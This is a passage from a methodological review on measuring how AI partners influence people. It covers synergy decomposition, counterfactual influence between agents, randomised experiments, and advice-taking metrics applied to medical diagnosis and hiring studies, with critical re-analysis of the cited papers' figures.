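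In the exclusive-or kitchen, neither past alone carries any information. None of the parts can be negative, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero and the whole bit is synergistic. For the alternating robot, each past alone carries 1 bit and so do the two together, so the whole bit is redundant. These results are intuitive, but they still describe prediction rather than influence. In the kitchen with the display, the decomposition assigns 1 bit of unique information to a robot that has no influence, and with the blocking robot every part is zero.

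Most cases are harder to split, because the three totals do not determine four unknowns. Suppose both players have just chosen by coin toss, and the person now goes right only if both were at the right pot. Each player's past alone carries 0.311 bits about the person's move, and together they carry 0.811. *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (Griffith and Ho, 2014) reports that researchers agree only that the redundancy in this AND rule lies between 0 and 0.311 bits. If the redundancy is 0, the robot's unique information is 0.311 bits and the synergy is 0.189. If it is 0.311, the robot has no unique information and the synergy is 0.5. The transfer entropy is 0.5 bits across the whole range.

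Some definitions of redundancy give odd results. Suppose the person's next action involves a pot and a spoon, and the robot's last choice determines the pot while the person's own last choice determines the spoon. Each past carries 1 bit of information about a different aspect of the action. Williams and Beer's original measure compares only the amounts of information and so, as Griffith and Ho explain, gives 1 bit of redundancy. By the arithmetic above, the robot's unique information is then zero and the synergy is 1 bit, although neither aspect of the action depends on both pasts together. In this scheme, overestimating redundancy always raises synergy by the same amount.

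Researchers still disagree about how to measure redundancy. In *Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order*, Kolchinsky (2026) tested six measures on two noisy sources that each observed a different, independent feature of the target. A popular measure called minimum mutual information, which defines redundancy as the smaller of the amounts of information the two sources individually provide about the target, gave 0.35 nats (half a bit) where there should be none. Kolchinsky favours a measure that counts information as redundant only if it could not outperform any single source on any decision problem. This measure gave zero, but it requires giving up the simple arithmetic that links redundancy and synergy. *Quantifying Redundant Information* had already left open whether any single measure could meet all the conditions that researchers find natural.

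Synergy is also an unreliable sign of interaction. In *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, synergy based on minimum mutual information fell as the coupling between simulated random walkers grew stronger. But synergy rose with the coupling after a simulated intervention separated the dynamics from the walkers' long-run distribution.

*Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018), written partly by two of the original critics, borrows a measure from cryptography. The measure is how large a secret two parties could share if one saw the robot's past and the other saw the person's next choice, while an eavesdropper saw the person's past. The paper approximates this by blurring the person's past in every possible way and taking the lowest resulting conditional mutual information between the robot's past and the person's next choice.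 The result is 1 bit for a person who copies a coin-tossing robot, and zero for the exclusive-or rule and the alternating robot. With the display, it would again be 1 bit. The latest revision acknowledges later work showing that significance tests on this quantity give more false positives than tests on transfer entropy. It recommends using transfer entropy to test for a link and the paper's own measure only for the link's strength.

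### A proposal for human-AI synergy

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want researchers to use these parts to test whether a person and an AI system achieve something together that neither brings alone. The human and the AI are the sources, and the task outcome is the target. A team counts as more than the sum of its members only if the synergistic part is above zero.

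For human-AI teams, Riedl and Rosas reinterpret an earlier study by Riedl and Ben Weidmann rather than running a new experiment. That study used a statistical model from educational testing to estimate people's ability to answer questions alone and with an AI. Riedl and Rosas argue by elimination that the results must reflect synergy. Solo and collaborative ability were distinct traits, so the results did not reflect only the person's own knowledge. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they were not simply copying it. On questions that were hard for people too, neither the person nor the AI had much knowledge for the other to duplicate. Yet people switched from a wrong solo answer to a right joint one on 31–38% of the hardest questions, compared with 17–19% of the easiest. Riedl and Rosas add that theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are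 thinking, predicted collaborative ability but not solo ability.

The argument by elimination depends on which variable represents the AI as a source, and no obvious choice makes it work. If the variable is whether the AI can answer a question alone, it is constant across the questions the AI always fails, so it carries no information, synergistic or otherwise, like the robot that never leaves the left pot. If the variable is whether the person has access to the AI, the improvement shows that access predicts success, so the AI's individual contribution is not zero. If the variable is what the AI wrote, a wrong answer may still contain a useful fact or formula, and someone would have to measure how well the text alone predicts the outcome.

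According to a footnote, the earlier study also estimated a formal decomposition and found credible positive synergy. This may be better evidence, though Riedl and Rosas accept that any such result depends on the chosen parts, target, timescale and redundancy measure. They have firmer evidence for machines alone, including experiments on groups of ten language-model agents. They also predict that messages from people with a strong theory of mind will activate the parts of a language model that handle synergistic information, but report no test of this.

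Even an accurate measurement of synergy would not show that the AI influenced the person, because synergy here is measured with respect to the task's outcome, not the person's behaviour. Suppose two cooks work in separate rooms, each finishes their dish half the time, independently of the other, and the meal succeeds only if both do. This is the AND rule again, so there are at least 0.189 bits of synergy about the meal, even though neither cook has affected the other.

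## Measuring influence by changing what the partner does

A researcher can restore a computer program to exactly the same state, change one input, and see what it would have done instead. This makes artificial agents the easiest subjects for measuring influence by intervention. Researchers who study people can't reset them this way, so they have to find substitutes for an exact rerun.

### Counterfactual influence

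Suppose an artificial cook takes the person's place in the original kitchen and follows the same policy. It picks left with probability 0.9 after the robot goes right, and with probability 0.1 after the robot goes left. The robot goes right nine times in ten. *Counterfactual influence* is how far the cook's predicted action probabilities shift when another action replaces the robot's real one. Jaques and colleagues compute it in three steps:

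1. Give the cook's policy the robot's real action. If the robot has gone right, the cook's probabilities are 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right.
2. Give the policy every action the robot could have taken, and average the results, weighting each action by how often the robot takes it in that situation. The average probability of left is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
3. Compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probabilities from step 1 and the average from step 2.

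As a formula, with x for the cook's action, y for the robot's real action, ỹ for each action it could have taken and s for the situation:

c = D( p(x|y,s) ‖ Σ p(ỹ|s) p(x|ỹ,s) )

The influence is 0.036 bits when the robot goes right and 1.786 bits when it goes left. Going left scores far higher because the robot rarely does it, so the average consists mostly of responses to going right.

Averaged over the robot's moves, the influence is 0.9 × 0.036 + 0.1 × 1.786 = 0.211 bits. As in the original kitchen, this equals the mutual information between the two actions. To see why, write out the average divergence:

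Σ p(y|s) Σ p(x|y,s) log₂ [ p(x|y,s) / p(x|s) ]

where p(x|s) is the average from step 2. Multiplying p(y|s) by p(x|y,s) gives the joint probability p(x,y|s), and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p(y|s) turns the expression into

Σ p(x,y|s) log₂ [ p(x,y|s) / ( p(x|s) p(y|s) ) ] = I(X;Y|s)

For this to measure influence, the situation s has to include everything that affects both actions. Jaques and colleagues include what the influenced agent sees and the state of its memory, because events from earlier steps could affect both agents. They can do this because they built the agents and can store every input. In the basic version, the influencing agent also has to act first, since otherwise each action would depend on the other.

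Counterfactual influence scores each action in the situation where it happened, whereas information flow averages over imposed actions. Counterfactual scores can be very uneven. When Jaques and colleagues let their agents send messages, an agent's influence was above its own average on fewer than 10% of time steps.

### Messages that nobody heeds

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, showed why researchers need to test how the listener responds. They trained pairs of agents to play a simple game with new payoffs in every round. Both agents saw the payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. The messages seemed meaningful because they carried information about the sender's next action. In games with two actions per player, the mutual information between message and action was 0.202.

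Lowe and colleagues then trained agents whose every message was replaced by a random one before the other agent received it. The mutual information between the original message and the sender's action was 0.198, almost the same as before, although the messages could no longer affect the other agent. The correlation arose because each agent used the same layers of its neural network to choose actions and messages, so the two were related even without any training in communication. When agents used separate networks for actions and messages, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

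Lowe and colleagues distinguish *positive signalling*, where a message is related to what the speaker sees or does, from *positive listening*, where a message changes what the listener does. To measure listening, they proposed the *causal influence of communication*. In each round, the researcher gives the listener every possible message, weights each by how often the speaker would send it, and computes the mutual information between message and response. In 89% of test rounds with two actions, and at least 97% with four or eight, changing the message had almost no effect on the listener's response.

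The published values for this measure seem to include an added constant. Mutual information should be zero when there is no effect, but the reported minimum is 1.386 for games with four possible messages, 1.792 for six and 2.303 for ten, which are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10. Subtracting these minimums from the averages leaves about 0.03 bits in the smallest games and less than 0.01 in the others, which supports the same conclusion.

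Computing the measure separately for each round also avoids a false negative. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always chooses the best response given that round's payoffs. Over many rounds, each response follows each announcement equally often, so their mutual information is zero, as with the heavy and light soup. But changing the announcement within a round would change the response, and the per-round measure detects that influence.

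Removing the messages is a less reliable test. Lowe and colleagues point out that neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so performance may drop without the messages even if they were useless. People can also react to silence. A cook whose robot suddenly stops beeping may pause to check whether it is broken.

### Choosing the alternatives

Like information flow, both measures weight the partner's possible actions by how often the partner takes them. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) describes a case where this is misleading. One agent nearly always says "u" and occasionally says "v", and a second agent always repeats what it hears. The second agent depends completely on the first, but the measured influence is low.

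Suppose the speaker says "u" 95% of the time and "v" the rest, and the listener repeats whatever it hears. Averaged over the speaker's usual messages, the listener says "u" with probability 0.95, so hearing "u" shifts the listener by only log₂(1/0.95) = 0.074 bits. Hearing "v" shifts it by log₂(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits. The average is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.29 bits. If the researcher makes both messages equally likely, the listener says each with probability 0.5, and either message shifts it by log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

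The 0.29 bits measure how much the speaker's ordinary variation affects the listener, which is the right figure for describing an interaction as it normally happens. The 1 bit measures how strongly the listener would respond if both messages were common, which matters more when judging what the speaker could cause by changing its habits. The 0.29-bit figure is also harder to estimate from recordings, because there is a 36% chance that the speaker never says "v" in 20 exchanges.

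With equal weights, the result depends on how the researcher lists the alternatives. If the list also includes a third message, "w", which the speaker never uses and which the listener answers with "v", the influence of "u" rises from 1 to 1.58 bits, while the figure weighted by the speaker's habits stays at 0.29. With a physical robot, equal weights could count driving into the person as much as stepping aside.

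These measures can also count the effects of partner behaviour that never occurred. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents to choose a tool for a piece of fruit, where one agent saw the fruit and the other saw the tools. In one version, they blocked communication, so each agent always received the same dummy message. Replacing it with other messages still gave average influence scores of 0.05 to 0.13, although the agents had exchanged no real messages. With communication, the scores were between 1.8 and 5.0.

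The highest of these scores are larger than the definition allows. When the average covers all ten possible messages equally, including the real one, the divergence cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of 10, or 3.32 bits. Bouchacourt and Baroni estimated the average from ten random draws. These draws miss the real message about a third of the time, which can make the divergence much larger. The scores are therefore not exact amounts of information, but the difference between blocked and open channels is large enough to hold despite this error.

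Neither set of weights compares the partner with no partner, or with one particular action such as waiting. Those comparisons need their own calculation, for which a difference of probabilities is often safer than a divergence. For the listener that copies perfectly, the divergence between its responses to "u" and "v" is infinite, while the difference in the probability of saying "u" is 1.

### Substitutes for rewinding a person

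When studying a person, researchers can use a model to predict the response they didn't observe, or they can randomize what the partner does and compare average responses. They can randomize either single actions or the partner's whole policy.

| Method | Quantity it estimates | Main assumptions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model of the person | Change in the predicted response to one action in one situation | The recording includes everything that affects both parties, and the partner has tried the alternatives in similar situations | Errors in the model look like influence, or hide it |
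| Random single actions | Average change in the next response | Chance alone sets the action, and the analysis accounts for earlier actions | Effects carry over from one step to the next |
| Random whole policies | Average change in behaviour over a session | Chance assigns people to policies, and the policies do not cause different people to drop out | The partner may behave unlike any that people would normally meet |

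The modelling approach also began with artificial agents. In one experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a neural network that learned to predict the other agents' next actions from what the agent had observed. The agent used these predictions, instead of the others' real policies, to estimate its influence on them. Inaccurate predictions make these estimates noisy, so the researchers counted influence only over agents in view, where the predictions were better.

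As with short recordings, noise tends to raise the estimate. Suppose a person ignores the robot and picks each pot half the time, and the model learns from 50 steps after each of the robot's two moves. The model could easily predict left with probability 0.55 after one move and 0.45 after the other, which would give an estimated influence of 0.007 bits when the true influence is zero. The estimate is too low if the model leaves out something relevant. In the example of the heavy and light soup, a model without data on the soup would miss the influence.

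Good predictions overall do not rule out either error. If a person has strong habits, a model can predict nine moves in ten correctly and still be wrong about how the person responds to the robot. If the robot never took the alternative action in similar situations, the model's prediction of the person's response is a guess. The best check is to choose some of the robot's actions at random and see whether the model predicts the average responses to them.

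### Randomising single actions

The robot can follow its normal policy most of the time and toss a coin at selected steps to decide which pot to visit. Let X be 1 if the person then picks left and 0 if they pick right. The average effect of sending the robot right instead of left is

τ = E[X(right)] − E[X(left)]

where E stands for the average over the selected steps and X(right) is the response the person would give if the robot went right. The coin makes the steps alike on average, so the researcher can estimate τ by subtracting the share of left choices after the robot went left from the share after it went right.

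Suppose there are 100 such steps with one person. The robot goes right on 50 of them and the person picks left 40 times, a share of 0.8. On the other 50, the robot goes left and the person picks left 15 times, a share of 0.3. The estimated effect is 0.5. If the responses are independent, its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.3 × 0.7/50) = 0.086

and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.67.

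That interval describes only one person, so a claim about people in general again requires one value per person. If eight people have effects of 0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.16. The standard error is 0.16/√8 = 0.057, which gives an interval from about 0.32 to 0.58.

*Carry-over* occurs when a person is still responding to something the partner did earlier. Suppose the person picks left with probability 0.5, and the robot's current and previous moves each raise that probability by 0.2 if the robot went right or lower it by 0.2 if it went left. If a coin toss decides every robot move, the estimated effect of the current move is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. But the probability would be 0.9 with a robot that always went right and 0.1 with one that always went left, a difference of 0.8. Randomizing single moves therefore gives the correct effect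 of one move, which is half the effect of switching between these two policies.

An estimate from single actions can also greatly exaggerate the lasting influence when people get used to the robot. Suppose the robot's current move shifts the probability up or down by 0.3, and the same move one step earlier shifts it back by 0.2. Changing one move from left to right then makes a difference of 0.6, but changing from always left to always right makes a difference of only 0.2.

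Choosing the robot's moves on a regular schedule makes the problem worse. In the first example, if the robot alternates between the pots, the effect of its previous move always cancels the effect of its current one, so the person picks left half the time throughout and the measured effect is zero. Choosing each move by an independent coin toss avoids this, and recording the earlier tosses lets the researcher estimate their effects too. Leaving several ordinary steps between the selected ones also helps, unless the robot's move has changed the kitchen, for example by filling a pot.

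Some carry-over lasts after the whole interaction has ended. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) uses data that Cabitza and Vicente collected from 289 medical students, who made simulated diagnoses with different kinds of AI support. It compares how accurately the students later diagnosed 30 cases without the AI. The correct answer was "positive" in all 30 cases, so the comparison can detect influence but can't distinguish students who learned the hidden rule from those who merely became readier to say "positive".

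### Randomising whole policies

To measure how a partner affects people over a session, the researcher can randomly assign each person to one of two partner policies and compare the groups' average behaviour. The formula for τ is the same, with the policies in place of left and right. The estimate includes carry-over, learning, and any adjustments the partner and person make to each other. It does not show which of the partner's actions caused the effect.

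Some studies compare an AI partner with a human one. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) randomly paired people with another person or with the language model GPT-5 for 50 rounds of a game about abstract figures, without telling them which. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports that teams of a person and an AI sent about 3.4 to 4.5 messages a minute, against 1.0 to 1.6 for pairs of people, but made far fewer edits. These rates are for whole teams, so part of the difference may come from the AI's own messages and from having one person editing instead of two.

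Other studies vary the AI. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) had 1,258 people design advertisements with AI agents. The study randomly set each agent high or low on each of five personality traits, so every participant contributed to the comparison for every trait. It measured the participants' own personalities but did not assign them. If certain people worked better with certain agents, the reason could therefore be something else about those people, such as their experience with advertising.

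Experiments on influence have to measure the person's behaviour as the outcome. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) built an AI partner for Overcooked with settings that encouraged or discouraged it from delivering dishes and from putting onions in the pot. In some rounds, they randomised the settings for each participant. This is close to an ideal experiment on influence, but the analysis covers scores, ratings and which partner people preferred. Comparing how many dishes people delivered under each setting would show how the partner changed the division of labour. Scores can miss such changes, as in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), where people playing Overcooked with an AI increasingly took on deliveries while the team's performance stayed about the same.

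Testing several policies on each person requires fewer participants but brings back carry-over, where habits learned with one partner affect how people play with the next. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), every participant played a four-minute game with each of three AI partners, in random order. The random order keeps any one partner from always benefiting from practice, but it doesn't prevent carry-over. Comparing only each participant's first game would remove this problem but discard two-thirds of the data.

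Influence is also harder to measure when several people share a group. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, placed a scripted fourth player among three people in a game where everyone could contribute tokens to a common fund. The scripted player always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. The researchers randomly assigned both this strategy and whether the player was labelled as human or AI. After each of ten rounds, people saw the group's total but not who had given what. The label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100, and differences between the strategies were small to negligible.

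The 246 people who finished the game formed 82 groups, or about 14 in each of the six conditions. Members of a group had been responding to each other for ten rounds, so they were not independent observations, although Mutzner and colleagues count about 40 such observations per condition. The comparison of strategies also should not control for the previous total. The script's tokens affected the other players only through that total, so controlling for it removes the influence the analysis is meant to measure.

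### What a scripted partner leaves out

A partner cannot respond to the person if its actions are decided by a coin toss or a random list made beforehand. Any relation between its actions and the person's later ones must therefore come from the partner influencing the person. The canal programs and the metronome phase of the virtual teacher experiment relied on this, although the canal programs still reacted to the state of the task. A full script also helps check the analysis, because any apparent transfer from person to partner must be an error.

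A script that replays a robot's usual movements loses the part of the robot's influence that depends on responding to the person. Suppose a robot blocks the left pot only after the person has ignored its suggestion. If people learn to comply, the robot hardly ever blocks the pot, but they comply because they expect it to do so if they don't. The script would contain almost no blocking and would exert none of this pressure. People may also treat a partner that never yields as an obstacle and stop trying to coordinate with it.

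Randomly assigning people to partner policies that respond to them keeps these effects. Researchers can then compare the groups fairly, but within a single session the person and the partner again influence each other.

### A herding experiment

bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming*, a preprint, tested three policies that responded to the person. Each participant worked with an artificial partner to herd three, four or five virtual cows into a circle in the middle of a field. A cow stayed still until a herder came within 10 metres and then moved away. The researchers randomly assigned students to a partner and analysed 62 of them, after excluding nine for incomplete sessions or technical problems.

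All the partners steered with the same equations, which imitate how people move, and differed only in how they chose the next cow. This design separates the effect of a partner's choices from the effect of how it moves. One partner, assigned to 22 people, followed rules drawn from human players, such as preferring cows closer to itself and farther from the other herder. Another, assigned to 20, had learned by playing with copies of itself. The third, also assigned to 20, had learned by playing with the rule-based partner.

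Each person played 24 rounds, the first six of which were practice. The researchers recorded which cow each player was herding 50 times a second, and compared that sequence with those of 21 people who had played the same role with a human partner. Their method stretched or compressed time to line up similar sequences, and scored the similarity from 0 to 1. A separate score measured how closely a player's path followed the areas of the field that human pairs had used.

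The partners differed as intended. With five cows, the rule-based partner's choices were more like a person's than those of the partner trained with it (by 0.029) or the one trained with copies of itself (by 0.060). The effect on the participants was much weaker. Their choices did not differ significantly between the three groups overall (p = 0.181), or in rounds with three or four cows. They did differ with five cows (p = 0.031), where people working with the rule-based partner scored 0.052 higher than those working with the partner trained with it. The participants' paths did not differ significantly in any comparison.

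bin Kamruddin and colleagues conclude that people adjust which target they choose but keep moving in the same way. The evidence for an adjustment is fragile. It appears in one of three sizes of herd, and a p-value of 0.031 would not pass a threshold divided by three. It also does not follow the predicted order. The partner trained with copies of itself was the least like a human, yet people working with it scored about the same as people with the rule-based partner. The researchers suggest that participants compensated for that partner's odd choices and left more decisions to the partner trained with the rule-based one, which they describe as speculation.

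The score may also have hidden some of the influence, because it measures how typical people's choices were. Two groups could choose quite different cows and still be equally far from the human average. Because the rounds started from fixed positions, a more direct test could compare how often people in the three groups herded each cow first, and then second, from each starting position. The second choice would show more of the partner's effect than the first, which would mostly reflect the layout of the field, but it would also include cases where the partner had simply taken the cow that the person would have chosen.

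## Measuring influence on advised decisions

The herding experiment did not record which cow each participant would have chosen with a different partner. When the partner gives advice instead of acting, an experimenter can ask for the person's own answer before showing them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer.

Suppose a cook judges whether each of 100 soups is ready, hears a robot's opinion and judges again. A head chef tastes every soup afterwards and settles who was right:

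| Cook's first answer | Robot's advice | Cook's final answer | Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 52 |
| right | right | wrong | 2 |
| right | wrong | right | 12 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 6 |
| wrong | right | right | 12 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 8 |

There are only two possible answers, so the cook and the robot agree when both are right or both are wrong.

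### Agreement, switching and reliance

The *agreement rate* is the share of final answers that match the advice, here 78% (52 + 6 + 12 + 8). But 62 of the cook's first answers matched the advice before the cook heard it. The agreement rate may therefore be high only because the cook and the adviser are both competent and judged the same soup.

The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. It leaves out the 62 soups on which the cook and the robot initially agreed. The cook disagreed with the robot on the other 38 and switched on 18 of them, which gives a switch fraction of 47%. This figure doesn't depend on whether the switches were correct.

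Two further measures separate good switches from bad ones. *Relative reliance on AI* is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person was wrong and the AI was right. For the cook it is 12 out of 20, or 0.60. *Relative reliance on self* is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right and the AI was wrong. For the cook it is 12 out of 18, or 0.67. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these measures with data from four medical studies, credits both to a 2022 paper by Schemmer and colleagues.

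These two scores are best read together. A cook who always switched would get 1 and 0, one who never switched would get 0 and 1, and one who tossed a coin would average 0.5 for each, so each pair adds up to 1. The cook's scores add up to 1.27, which suggests some skill in telling good advice from bad. But so few soups enter each score that the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 0.96 to 1.57, which includes 1.

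For numerical answers, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If the cook thinks a stew needs 60 minutes, the robot says 80 and the cook settles on 70, the cook has moved 10 of the 20 minutes towards the advice, so the weight is 10/20 = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the cook ignores the advice and 1 if the cook adopts it. Campagner and colleagues print the formula with absolute values, so a cook who moved away from the advice, from 60 minutes to 50, would also get 0.5. They also say that a negative weight suggests the person discarded the advice, but the formula can only give a negative weight without the absolute values.

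The weight becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first answer. A cook who first says 60, is advised 61 and settles on 65 has a weight of 5, and a few such cases can dominate an average. For yes-or-no answers, the weight is 1 for a switch and 0 for no switch, so its average is the switch fraction.

### What a change of mind leaves out

The switch fraction and both reliance scores exclude the 62 soups on which the robot confirmed the cook's first answer. Yet confirmation may stop a doubtful cook from wavering, or make the cook more confident and less likely to check again. The weight of advice can't measure these effects either, because its formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first answer.

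People can also change their answers on a second look without being influenced by the advice. For example, a cook might taste the soup again and notice that the carrots are hard. If the robot is usually right, such corrections will usually make the cook agree with it, and all of these measures will count them as responses to the robot. Suppose the cook with the stew would have moved from 60 minutes to 65 just by thinking again. Then only half of the move to 70 came from the advice, so the weight should be 0.25.

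Asking people to answer before they see the advice may also change how they respond to it. A person who has just written down an answer may defend it to stay consistent, rejecting advice they would otherwise have taken. Thinking the case through first could instead make people better at spotting bad advice. If every participant gives a first answer, researchers can't tell which of these happened, because they have no comparison group that saw the advice without answering first.

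### Randomising the advice

Withholding the advice from a random group of cooks shows how much their answers change from a second tasting alone. These cooks taste each soup twice without hearing the robot, while the experimenter records what the robot would have said. Suppose their first answers also match the hidden advice on 62 soups out of 100. At the second tasting, they switch to the hidden advice on 8 of the other 38 soups and away from it on 6 of the 62. Their final agreement is 62 + 8 − 6 = 64%, compared with 78% for the cooks who heard the robot.

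The advice therefore raised agreement by 14 percentage points. Of these, 10 came from extra switches to the advised answer (18 instead of 8), and 4 came from confirming advice, which made cooks less likely to change their answers (2 instead of 6). Comparing only the advised cooks' answers before and after the advice would have given 16 points and missed the effect of confirmation.

Both groups of cooks had to give a first answer. To measure how this affects the advice's influence, an experimenter can randomly excuse half of each group from answering first. Suppose the excused cooks' final answers agree with the robot's advice 85% of the time if they hear it and 62% if they don't. The advice then raises agreement by 23 percentage points, compared with 14 among the cooks who answered first, so answering first reduced its influence by 9 points. The 23-point figure is more relevant to an AI system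 that shows its advice immediately.

The experimenter can also give different people different advice on the same case. Suppose some cooks hear that a stew needs 75 minutes and others hear 85, and their final answers average 68 and 72. The answers differ by 4 minutes and the advice by 10, so the weight on the advice is 0.4. This method doesn't require people to answer before they hear the advice, and the effect of considering the case a second time can't distort the result because it is the same in both groups. The method does not measure the effect of hearing advice compared with hearing none. The result also applies only to advice in that range, since cooks who heard 300 minutes would probably ignore it.

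### Four studies of doctors

Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four studies in which clinicians made an initial diagnosis, saw advice from an AI and then made a final diagnosis. They report totals of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the four samples they describe add up to 314 people. In three of the studies, the AI was a simulation with accuracy fixed at 70% or 80%. The remaining study, on X-rays, used a trained model that was 78% accurate.

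To separate influence from agreement, Campagner and colleagues use an *influence index*. They first adjust each agreement rate for chance, since two people who guess will often agree:

adjusted agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The index is the adjusted agreement between the final answers and the advice, minus the adjusted agreement between the first answers and the advice. For the soups, suppose "ready" and "not ready" are equally common, so that chance agreement is 50%. The adjusted agreement is then 0.56 after the advice and 0.24 before it, and the index is 0.32. (Campagner and colleagues suggest a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha for the adjustment, which gives nearly the same result.)

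They do not report agreement before the advice, but it follows from the shares of answers that changed towards the AI and away from it:

| Study | Clinicians | Agreement before advice | Agreement after | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 75% | 81% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 69% | 79% | 0.18 |
| Knee scans (MRI) | 12 | 71% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 58% | 72% | 0.27 |

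Agreement and influence differ because most of the final agreement existed at the start. The endoscopy study has the highest agreement of the four, but clinicians changed only 8% of their diagnoses. In the X-ray study, clinicians initially agreed with the AI less often and changed 24%, so the index is twice as high even though final agreement was lower. If chance agreement is 50%, the index is twice the rise in agreement, and this rule comes within 0.02 of all four reported values.

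The X-ray figure is the least certain. Seven orthopaedists read 12 images, which gives only 84 decisions if each read every image once. Campagner and colleagues report that advice brought the most junior doctors into agreement with the AI on 27% of images, with a 95% interval from 26% to 28%. Even if those doctors had made all 84 decisions, and the decisions were independent, the interval would extend more than nine points either side of 27%, rather than one. The MRI results are also puzzling, because the index is zero for the whole study but positive, between 0.03 and 0.18, in every breakdown by expertise, confidence and skill.

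Campagner and colleagues describe no group that looked at cases twice without advice, so part of each index may reflect the second look rather than the advice. This is a particular concern for the endoscopy study, where clinicians watched each video unaided and then again with the AI's marks on it. A doctor who missed a lesion the first time might have spotted it the second time even without the marks.

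The order of events also matters when interpreting the findings on explanations. The researchers conclude that explaining the AI's advice made people use it less well, and in the ECG study the index for novices was 0.41 for plain advice and 0.08 for explanations. But the explanation always came after the advice. By then the novices already agreed with the AI on 82% of traces, so there was little left to change, and the explanation raised agreement to 86%. The researchers had also made 40% of the explanations wrong or not fully relevant.

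A high index doesn't mean that the advice helped. In the X-ray study, the index was 0.46 for doctors with low confidence and 0.16 for confident ones, yet slightly more of the less confident doctors' changes made the diagnosis worse than made it better. To measure whether advice helps, Campagner and colleagues use *appropriate influence*, which compares how often people responded well to the advice with how often they would have done so by chance. Responding well means switching to a right answer or rejecting wrong advice. When the person and the AI already agree, it means gaining confidence if both are right and losing confidence if both are wrong.

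Unlike the older measures, this one gives some credit to advice that confirms a decision. But a radiologist who is right and already certain can't become more confident, so correct advice that confirms the diagnosis counts as a failure. The chance baseline also makes no allowance for confidence staying the same. The MRI study's score of −0.59 may partly reflect steady confidence rather than poor use of the AI.

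### Biased recommendations in hiring

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) varied the advice itself in a hiring experiment. Participants had four minutes to shortlist three of five applicants for a job. Two applicants were white, two belonged to one other racial group, and the researchers matched all four on quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and club memberships on the résumés signalled race. After exclusions, the analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 shortlists.

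Each person made one shortlist without AI and then, in random order, three with recommendations from a simulated AI. One set of recommendations was neutral, with one applicant from each of the two groups. The others favoured one group, either moderately or so strongly that the AI recommended both applicants from that group and neither from the other. The favoured group was chosen at random for each person.

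For high-status jobs, people chose a white majority on 49.3% of shortlists without AI and 48.8% with neutral recommendations. This rose to 90.4% when the AI recommended only white applicants and fell to 9.3% when it recommended only non-white applicants, so about nine shortlists in ten followed the AI in both cases. For low-status jobs, these figures were 84.8% and 13.8%, compared with 41.4% without AI.

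Opposite recommendations moved the outcome by 81 percentage points for high-status jobs and 71 for low-status ones, which is strong evidence of influence that doesn't depend on a first answer. The comparison with no AI is a little weaker because that shortlist always came first, so people had more practice by the time they saw recommendations. The neutral recommendations are a better baseline and lead to the same conclusion. Wilson and colleagues also dropped 345 shortlists that included the unqualified applicant. Since the AI never recommended that applicant, the advice may have affected which shortlists they dropped, though this could hardly explain so large a gap.

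The design made the advice easy to follow. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, and choosing three forced a majority one way or the other. Anyone who accepted both recommended applicants and added a third produced the majority that the AI favoured. People might have resisted the advice more if the AI had passed over clearly better applicants.

People's opinions of the advice poorly predicted how much it influenced them. Recommendations that strongly favoured non-white applicants for high-status jobs reduced white majorities by about 45 percentage points even among people who later called the recommendations poor. People who said the recommendations were unimportant hardly changed their choices when the AI strongly favoured the stereotypical group, but shifted by 49 points on average when it favoured the other group.

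Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that the experiment reveals a serious threat to people's ability to make their own decisions. They assume that choices without AI reflected people's own beliefs and values. But an even split between equally good applicants might reflect either a commitment to fairness or indifference about which to pick. The experiment shows that recommendations changed people's choices, but it can't distinguish between overriding their values and influencing a choice they were indifferent about.

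### Influence that spreads between teammates

Advice can also affect people who never receive it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026) report two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI changed the language teammates shared, what they paid attention to together, how they understood the task and how well they bonded. The effects held across different tasks, settings and qualities of AI, and Riedl and colleagues conclude that exposure alone is enough to produce them.

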